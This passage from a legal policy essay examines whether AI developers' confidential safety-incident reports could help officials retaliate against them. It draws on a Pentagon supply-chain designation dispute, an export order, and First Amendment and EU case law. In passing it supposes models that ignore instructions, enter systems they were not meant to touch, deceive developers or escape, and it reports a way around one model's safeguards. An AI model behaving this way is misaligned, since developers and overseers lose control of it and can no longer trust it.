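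The law before Lin covers only an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law isn't limited to adversaries, and it also covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that this required no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could build its own limits into a future one.

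The majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for what it had said. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the 2018 law to cover deception and sabotage. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

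The government also has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical product. A commander who depends on Claude needs to know that it will work, even if the company has principled reasons for limiting it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude a developer over a contract dispute without showing that the developer's models have ever failed.

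### The June export order

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that kept users from its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a smaller group.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it had to disable both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

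Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear who told the officials. If Anthropic reported the weakness itself, officials would have used the company's own disclosure against it. If an outside researcher or a competitor found it, the order would show how much officials can do without a report from the company.

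Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that the same method drew similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the department had not restricted. The company had an interest in saying so. If the claim was true, the department treated similar weaknesses differently, though it may have known about only one or thought Anthropic's model more dangerous overall.

Observers disagreed about the motive for the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he said. If he was right, a developer's press releases can expose it to punishment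 as much as its confidential reports can.

### A more convincing reason

Officials had ample power in both disputes, but they struggled to give a convincing explanation. Lin noted that federal agencies had worked with Anthropic for years without documenting any supply-chain concerns. Michael wrote his analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

She contrasted this with a case brought by a federal employees' union, in which an appeals court held that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation. The court reasoned that the order itself had "legitimate grounding in national security concerns" and that the government would have issued it anyway.

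Safety reports could supply that kind of grounding. Suppose the Pentagon had held a dozen accurate reports of Claude ignoring instructions or entering systems it was not supposed to touch. Michael could have quoted those and left out the press interviews. The designation would then have looked like a cautious response to known failures, even if Hegseth's motive had been the same. Officials would have had to explain why similar reports from other developers did not worry them, but only if someone outside the government knew about those reports.

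The value of a developer's safety reports to hostile officials depends on how much evidence courts demand. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Pentagon hardly needs the reports, since a company's refusal of a contract term can be reason enough to punish it. If more judges follow Lin and insist on real evidence of danger, crude retaliation would become harder, but officials would have more use for reports that record real failures.

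### Cheaper evidence and quieter steps

With a safety report, officials do not have to open an investigation and draft a subpoena, steps that would warn the company that it is a target. The company will also struggle to dispute facts it wrote down itself.

Better information can help an honest official too. The Pentagon's memo was wrong about the basic question of whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared this up if the Pentagon had asked. A technical report on file might have prevented the mistake, or at least made it harder to defend.

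Large measures also attract a lot of opposition. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's and the President's actions, less than a month after they were announced on social media. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

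An official with a file of reports can take steps too small to provoke such a reaction, like asking for more documents about an incident, calling the engineers in for a meeting, or delaying a decision the company is waiting for. These steps would look like ordinary supervision, which they usually are. A company would struggle to persuade a judge, or even a journalist, that a polite letter about a real safety failure was punishment for a speech.

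But small steps may be too weak to change what a frontier developer says. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" after the designation, although Lin's order was protecting it by then. A funding round valued the company at $965 billion around the time of the June export order. If the threatened loss of several billion dollars did not silence Anthropic, a few awkward letters probably would not either. Small steps might work better on a narrower matter, such as whether the company testifies against a particular bill.

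### Companies that sell nothing to the government

The Pentagon's power comes mainly from what it buys. Hegseth tried to extend that power by barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. A lawful designation would therefore do little harm to a developer with no direct or indirect defence customers.

Export controls reach further, because nearly every frontier developer has foreign users and employees. But an official who wants to restrict one company's model needs a plausible security concern about it, and a safety report could contain one. The concern can also come from elsewhere, as the June order shows.

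The objection is weakest for state officials, because California's Attorney General and New York's DFS cannot impose export controls or designate a developer a military supply-chain risk. They can investigate and sue developers that have no contracts with them, and a confidential report could give them a reason to do so. But they don't need a report, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI showed.

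### A developer with no file and one with a full file

Suppose two developers of equal size have just criticised the government. One has never sent officials a safety report, while the other has reported every incident for three years.

| What officials might do | Developer with no reports | Developer with a full file |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a contract | They can, as long as they follow procurement law | They can, and may find a better explanation in the file |
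| Restrict a model's export | They need to learn of a danger from someone else | The company may have described the danger itself |
| Open a state investigation | They need a complaint, a news story or an employee's report | An old incident report may be enough |
| Leak an embarrassing fact | They have to find one first | They can choose from several |
| Accuse the company of hiding an incident | Easy if one comes to light | Hard if the company reported it on time |
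| Suddenly treat an old problem as urgent | They can say they have only just learned of it | The date on the report shows when they knew |

A developer with no safety reports on file is safer from leaks and easy investigations, but officials can still cancel its contracts. It may have had no incidents or failed to look for them, but officials who dislike it will probably suggest that it chose not to report them.

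A file could matter most by making one of the government's heavier measures more likely to succeed. Suppose a measure would cost a developer $2 billion, and officials have a 10% chance of imposing it and winning in court. If a full file raised that chance to 15%, the developer's expected loss would rise by $100 million (0.05 × $2 billion). Even an increase of one percentage point would add $20 million, nearly three times the $7 million maximum fine for seven violations in California.

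Safety reports would not help officials who were certain to win without them. The reports could also help the developer. If a good reporting record reduced the officials' chance of winning from 10% to 8%, the developer's expected loss would fall by $40 million.

### How reporting can protect a developer

Lin's ruling gives some reason to expect that what officials already know about a developer can help it challenge a punishment. Much of the evidence that helped Anthropic concerned what the government already knew about the company and how it had acted on that knowledge. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting. The two disputed limits on Claude had been in place for about two years, and officials had not previously called them a security risk.

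Anthropic had also briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in April. Agencies then discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said some had begun using it. The early briefings helped make this cooperation possible. Lin thought the government's willingness to cooperate was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

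Safety reports could create similar evidence. If a developer reports an incident in March and officials say nothing about it until the developer criticises them in October, the officials will have trouble explaining why the incident has become urgent. The developer can prove when it reported the incident by producing its own dated copy of the report. A developer that never reported the incident can't make this argument, and officials can also accuse it of failing to report.

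This protection depends on reports that describe failures honestly without making the developer look reckless, which is not always possible. Anthropic benefited partly because agencies had no documented supply-chain concern before the dispute. A developer that had reported many escapes and deceptive models would not have that advantage, even if it had reported them promptly.

Anthropic's openness about Mythos did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting Mythos 5 in June or the SI Force from rebuking the company in October. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but still ruled against it. A record of good faith may not help a company much under a law that applies regardless of motive.

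## What a developer could prove in court

Anthropic won against the Pentagon before Judge Lin partly because officials had put their irritation in writing and had no documented safety concern. A developer with a real safety lapse on file would find it harder to win.

Larch and Rowan are two invented companies. In January, each files a report with California saying that a model deceived its developer and admitting that staff skipped a check promised in the company's safety framework. In March, Larch's chief executive publicly calls the state's attorney general incompetent. In June, the attorney general sues Larch over the skipped check, seeking the maximum penalty of $1 million, and does nothing about Rowan. Larch concedes the lapse. It believes the lawsuit is punishment for the criticism, but it has never seen Rowan's report.

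### If the attorney general made a threat

In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, distinguished coercion from retaliation by timing. An official coerces by threatening harm to stop speech, and retaliates by punishing past speech.

To prove coercion, Larch would need to show that a reasonable listener would take the attorney general's words or conduct as a threat of official action against Larch, and that she meant to suppress or punish its speech. The Supreme Court set out that test when it revived the NRA's case in 2024, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), courts look at the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener,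 whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences.

Larch's main obstacle is that nobody threatened it. If an aide had phoned in February and promised to forget the January report as long as the chief executive stayed quiet, Larch would have a strong claim, because the Supreme Court has said that an offer to "look the other way" can be just as coercive as a threat to prosecute. Larch's lapse was real, but that would not excuse the attorney general. The NRA's insurers had sold illegal policies, and the Court held that Vullo still could not use those violations to suppress speech.

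A company that stays quiet because it has seen what happened to others has no such phone call to offer as evidence. It also cannot sue an official for criticising it harshly, since officials may argue for their views as forcefully as they like.

### If the lawsuit was punishment

To support a retaliation claim, Larch would normally have to prove that its criticism was protected speech and was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision to sue. The attorney general could then defeat the claim by showing that she would have sued anyway.

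A company that ran homes for elderly people in Washington State won an early round of a similar case, *CarePartners v. Lashway* (Callahan, 2008). One of its owners, Joseph Kilkelly, had appealed a $300 fine, lobbied state senators and argued with regulators about sprinkler rules. In 2003 the state found that two of the company's homes had no sprinklers and too many residents who could not easily escape a fire, and it revoked one home's licence. A 1998 fire that killed eight people at another home had shown how serious the danger was.

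But internal emails suggested that officials had avoided discussing Kilkelly's offer to install sprinklers. One official wrote that he would "hate like hell" to see the system punish someone who wanted to put things right. The company's lawyer said a state lawyer had given her the impression that Kilkelly was not one of the department's favourite people. Five years after the state revoked the licence, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, refused to give the officials immunity at that stage. It had not decided whether they retaliated.

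Larch would also have to connect the motive to the person who made the decision. In *McCue v. Bradstreet* (2015), as summarised by Justia, a farmer who had lost his farm accused a state agriculture commissioner of retaliation. An appeals court rejected the claim over three actions the department took after the commissioner had reportedly stepped aside, but let the farmer pursue it over a fourth. If career lawyers at the attorney general's office proposed the case against Larch before the speech, a hostile email from their boss in April might not matter.

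### How a genuine lapse can defeat the claim

The Supreme Court has made retaliation harder to prove in criminal cases. William Moore, who ran a company that sold mail-reading machines, lobbied Congress about the Postal Service's technology and said he was later prosecuted in retaliation. MTSU's *Hartman v. Moore (2006)* explains that the Court required people in his position to prove there was no probable cause, meaning no reasonable basis for the charge. The Court extended this rule to arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019).

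*Nieves* left a narrow exception for offences for which officers usually don't make arrests. If police arrest a vocal critic for jaywalking, for instance, he can still sue even though he did jaywalk, provided he has objective evidence that they don't arrest similar people who haven't criticised them.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the exception somewhat easier to use in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas, organised a petition to remove the city manager. The petition was later found in her binder, and she spent an evening in jail on a charge of removing a government record. She conceded probable cause, but she had searched a decade of local cases, including 215 felony indictments under the same law, and found none about taking a document of this kind. The lower court wanted examples of specific people who had done the same thing and not been arrested. The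 Supreme Court ruled that this requirement was too strict and that her survey was a permissible kind of evidence.

If these rules applied to Larch, its own January report would be the attorney general's best defence. Larch admitted in the report that the check was skipped, and that admission would provide the reasonable basis for suing.

Courts have not settled whether the probable-cause rule covers a civil penalty:

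- The Eleventh Circuit applied it to a town's civil lawsuit in 2019, so a reasonable basis for suing will generally defeat the claim there, as FMG Law explains.
- The Sixth Circuit's *Berry Meadows v. James Enyeart* (2015) sided with officials who had probable cause to believe that a man had broken septic-tank rules. The court concluded that they would have brought the administrative case against him whether or not they also wanted revenge.
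- The Ninth Circuit used the ordinary test in the care-home case, but that was before *Nieves*.
- The Second Circuit described the ordinary test for the NRA's retaliation claim in 2025, without deciding whether Vullo would have acted anyway.

Larch would therefore have a better chance in California or New York than in Florida, which the Eleventh Circuit covers. If a court applied the stricter rule, Larch would struggle to use the jaywalking exception. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Gonzalez* that a lack of similar cases may prove little when the conduct is new. California's AI law took effect only in 2026, so a lack of earlier lawsuits could mean that Larch was the first. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought courts could also consider timing and unusual procedures, which would help Larch if the attorney general skipped a step her office normally takes.

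### Comparing Larch with Rowan

Alito also wrote that the strongest evidence for the exception is proof that the defendant let other people off for comparable behaviour. Rowan's report could supply that proof, which two other claims depend on even more.

The first possible claim is selective prosecution. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and written to officials to say so. Hundreds of thousands of men had failed to register, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. Many of these were protesters. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because Wayte had not shown that the government treated protesters worse than other men whose names it had. He also had to show that officials chose him because of his protest, which required more than showing they knew their policy would catch protesters.

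*Wayte* disadvantages developers that report honestly, because a state could lawfully pursue only the lapses that companies admit, even if a company that hid its lapses went unpunished. Larch has a better argument than Wayte did because Rowan also admitted lapses.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how much evidence a defendant may need before a court will order prosecutors to disclose their files. Black defendants facing crack-cocaine charges in Los Angeles pointed out that all 24 similar cases closed by the public defender's office in 1991 had involved black defendants. The Supreme Court refused them access because they had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. *Armstrong* was a criminal case, but a court asked to examine the motives behind a civil penalty might be similarly cautious. Larch would have trouble meeting a similar requirement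 because it cannot identify Rowan, whose report is confidential.

The second claim is unequal treatment. Grace Olech asked her village in Illinois to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She said the village was angry about an earlier lawsuit. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", meaning she did not have to belong to a mistreated group. She had to show that officials intentionally treated her differently from people in a similar position and had no rational reason for doing so.

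*Olech* would not require Larch to prove a political motive, but officials can easily pass its rational-reason test. The attorney general could say that Larch's model was more powerful, that Rowan repeated the check sooner, or that she wanted a test case and had the resources for only one.

*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) then narrowed these claims. The Court held that public employees could not bring them, because employers have to make many subjective decisions about individuals. It gave the example of a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many, and said the driver can't complain of unequal treatment merely because the others weren't stopped. An attorney general would compare herself to that officer. In 2010, a medical laboratory lost such a claim in the Second Circuit, but the court held that *Engquist* does not rule out every such claim against a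 regulator.

Larch also could not make the state punish Rowan. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs not approved for executions, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion. The ruling does not bind state courts, but they too are reluctant to order prosecutions.

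### Could Larch get Rowan's report?

The report is exempt from public-records requests, but a court could still order the state to give it to Larch as evidence in a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge would weigh the state's need for confidentiality against Larch's need for the evidence. California courts apply a similar test to information that officials received in confidence. The judge could read the report privately, black out technical details, or let only Larch's outside lawyers see it. Rowan would probably object, because it would not want a competitor's lawyers reading about its failures.

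Larch would have difficulty reaching the stage where the parties exchange evidence, because a federal court will normally dismiss a lawsuit before then unless the complaint describes a plausible claim. Larch can't describe a report that it doesn't know exists. Its best option is probably a retaliation claim, since the timing of the lawsuit against it and any hostile public remarks might be enough to avoid dismissal without comparing its treatment with that of other developers. If the claim survived, Larch could then ask for other developers' files.

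California's yearly report might also help Larch. Suppose it counts nine incidents in which a developer skipped a promised check, and court records show only one resulting lawsuit. Larch could then argue, as Gonzalez did, that officials usually leave this lapse unpunished, and it wouldn't have to name Rowan. But the state may not publish categories that detailed, and some of the other eight cases might still be under investigation.

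Even Rowan's report might not be enough, because if the Office of Emergency Services had passed the attorney general only Larch's report, she could truthfully say she had never heard of Rowan's lapse. Larch would also need the record of which reports the office had shared, when, and at whose request.

### What Larch could win

If Larch proved retaliation, it would most likely get a court order requiring the attorney general to stop retaliating. States are generally immune from federal lawsuits for damages, but a company can ask a federal court to order a state official to stop violating the Constitution. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights—First Amendment—Citizen Plaintiff* notes that the official must have some connection with enforcing the challenged law. California's attorney general meets this requirement because she enforces SB 53.

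Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, obtained such an order against the Attorney General of Texas, Ken Paxton. He had demanded a wide range of its records after it reported that Elon Musk's social network X was showing advertisements beside antisemitic posts. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, Edwards and Henderson (2025) upheld the order, finding that the investigation itself had done harm because reporters had censored themselves and other journalists had become less willing to work with them. But Larch's attorney general would probably be more careful than Paxton, who had called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization" in a press release and did not dispute in the trial court that he was retaliating.

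A judge later blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand for records from the same group, calling it a "straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the SI Force.

Media Matters went to court while officials were still asking for documents, but the attorney general has already sued Larch. Federal courts usually refuse to interrupt a state's enforcement case unless the state brought it in bad faith, so Larch would probably have to raise retaliation as a defence in the California court. If the defence succeeded, Larch would avoid the penalty but might recover nothing for the customers it lost in the meantime.

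#### The NRA case after 2024

Larch would have to sue the attorney general personally to recover those losses, and the NRA's experience is discouraging. The trial court dismissed the NRA's selective-enforcement claim in 2021 because Vullo had absolute immunity, which protects officials when they act like prosecutors. The NRA's coercion and retaliation claims survived until July 2025, when the Second Circuit held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects an official from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that what she did was unlawful.

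In those earlier cases, officials pressured a speaker or someone who carried the speaker's message, such as a book distributor or a billboard company. Vullo allegedly pressured insurers, whose policies were not speech. The judges held that a reasonable official in 2017 and 2018 might not have known this was unlawful. They noted that they had got the constitutional question wrong themselves in 2022.

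The NRA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that under this reasoning a governor who opposed abortion could have made insurers drop NARAL, an abortion-rights group, and still had immunity. The Court declined on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog). Vullo will pay no damages, and the case ended without a trial on what she said to Lloyd's.

The ruling damages Larch's case less than it might seem, because the attorney general acted against Larch directly and the Second Circuit distinguished Vullo's case from a long list of earlier lawsuits about direct retaliation. In one, a nursing home accused New York health officials of unusually strict enforcement after it beat them in an earlier proceeding. An official who pressured a developer's insurers or cloud provider today would also struggle to claim that the law was unclear, because the Supreme Court addressed that tactic in 2024.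 Absolute immunity is a bigger problem for Larch, since it usually protects a government lawyer's decision to bring a case, whatever her motive.

### If the attorney general leaks the report instead

Suppose that the attorney general never sues, and in June a newspaper publishes Larch's January report. The public-records exemption doesn't necessarily make the leak illegal, because courts in California and New York have generally read such exemptions as permission to withhold a record, not as a ban on releasing it. The incident-reporting section of California's AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets no penalty for an official who reveals a report.

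Larch would have to rely on more general laws:

| Law | Whom it covers | Possible penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Secrets Act | Federal officials | Up to a year in prison, a fine and loss of the job | Does not cover state officials |
| California Government Code, section 1098 | California public officials | Criminal conviction for a misdemeanour | Applies only to disclosures for financial gain |
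| California civil-service rules | State employees | Discipline, including dismissal | Do not cover an elected attorney general |
| New York Public Officers Law, section 74 | State officers and employees | Up to $10,000, suspension or removal | The violation must be knowing and intentional |

The Trade Secrets Act covers confidential information about a company's operations as well as trade secrets. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it. They can ask a court to stop a federal agency from officially releasing their records if they learn of the plan in time, but a leaker gives them no warning.

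The Constitution gives a company some protection if the government breaks a promise of secrecy. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that trade secrets are a form of property, so the government may owe compensation for destroying their value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this to pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not to data it submitted after the law changed. In 2002 an appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though the government had made no explicit promise.

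These cases concerned disclosure under a law, and an employee's secret leak may not count as the state's own act. Part of the information's value must also come from competitors not having it. Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability might qualify. A skipped safety check probably would not, because Larch wants to hide it from customers and voters more than from competitors.

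Larch could also argue that the leak was retaliation, but courts are wary of treating damaging publicity as punishment. In *Mulligan v. Nichols* (2016), a banker said that Los Angeles police and their union had smeared him in the press after he sought compensation for an alleged beating. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim and set a demanding standard for retaliation claims based on what officials say.

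Larch would first have to identify the leaker. California's constitution protects journalists from contempt if they refuse to name a source, and New York's shield law gives confidential sources even stronger protection. Federal courts protect sources less. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist, sued the government after officials told reporters that he was a suspected spy. Judges held several reporters in contempt for refusing to name their sources. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle. But he sued under the Privacy Act, which applies to federal agencies and protects individuals, so Larch could not use it.

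### The European Union

EU law forbids leaks more clearly. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires Commission officials to keep professional secrets, including information about companies, even after they leave their posts.

A developer fined by the Commission could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. One ground is misuse of powers, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. The developer would need objective and consistent evidence of the hidden purpose, and such claims rarely succeed. Under the AI Act, the EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer could argue that the amount was excessive without proving a bad motive. But it could not escape a deserved fine by showing that the Commission had spared a rival, because EU courts do not let one offender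 benefit from unlawful leniency towards another.

Victims of a breach of confidence can seek damages from the EU. Stanley Adams secretly gave the Commission documents about price-fixing by his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission failed to protect his identity, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless.

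Volkswagen had less success in 2000, after details of a planned fine reached the press before the Commission had adopted it. The court agreed that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality, but refused to annul the decision on that ground because Volkswagen had not shown that it would have been different without the leak.
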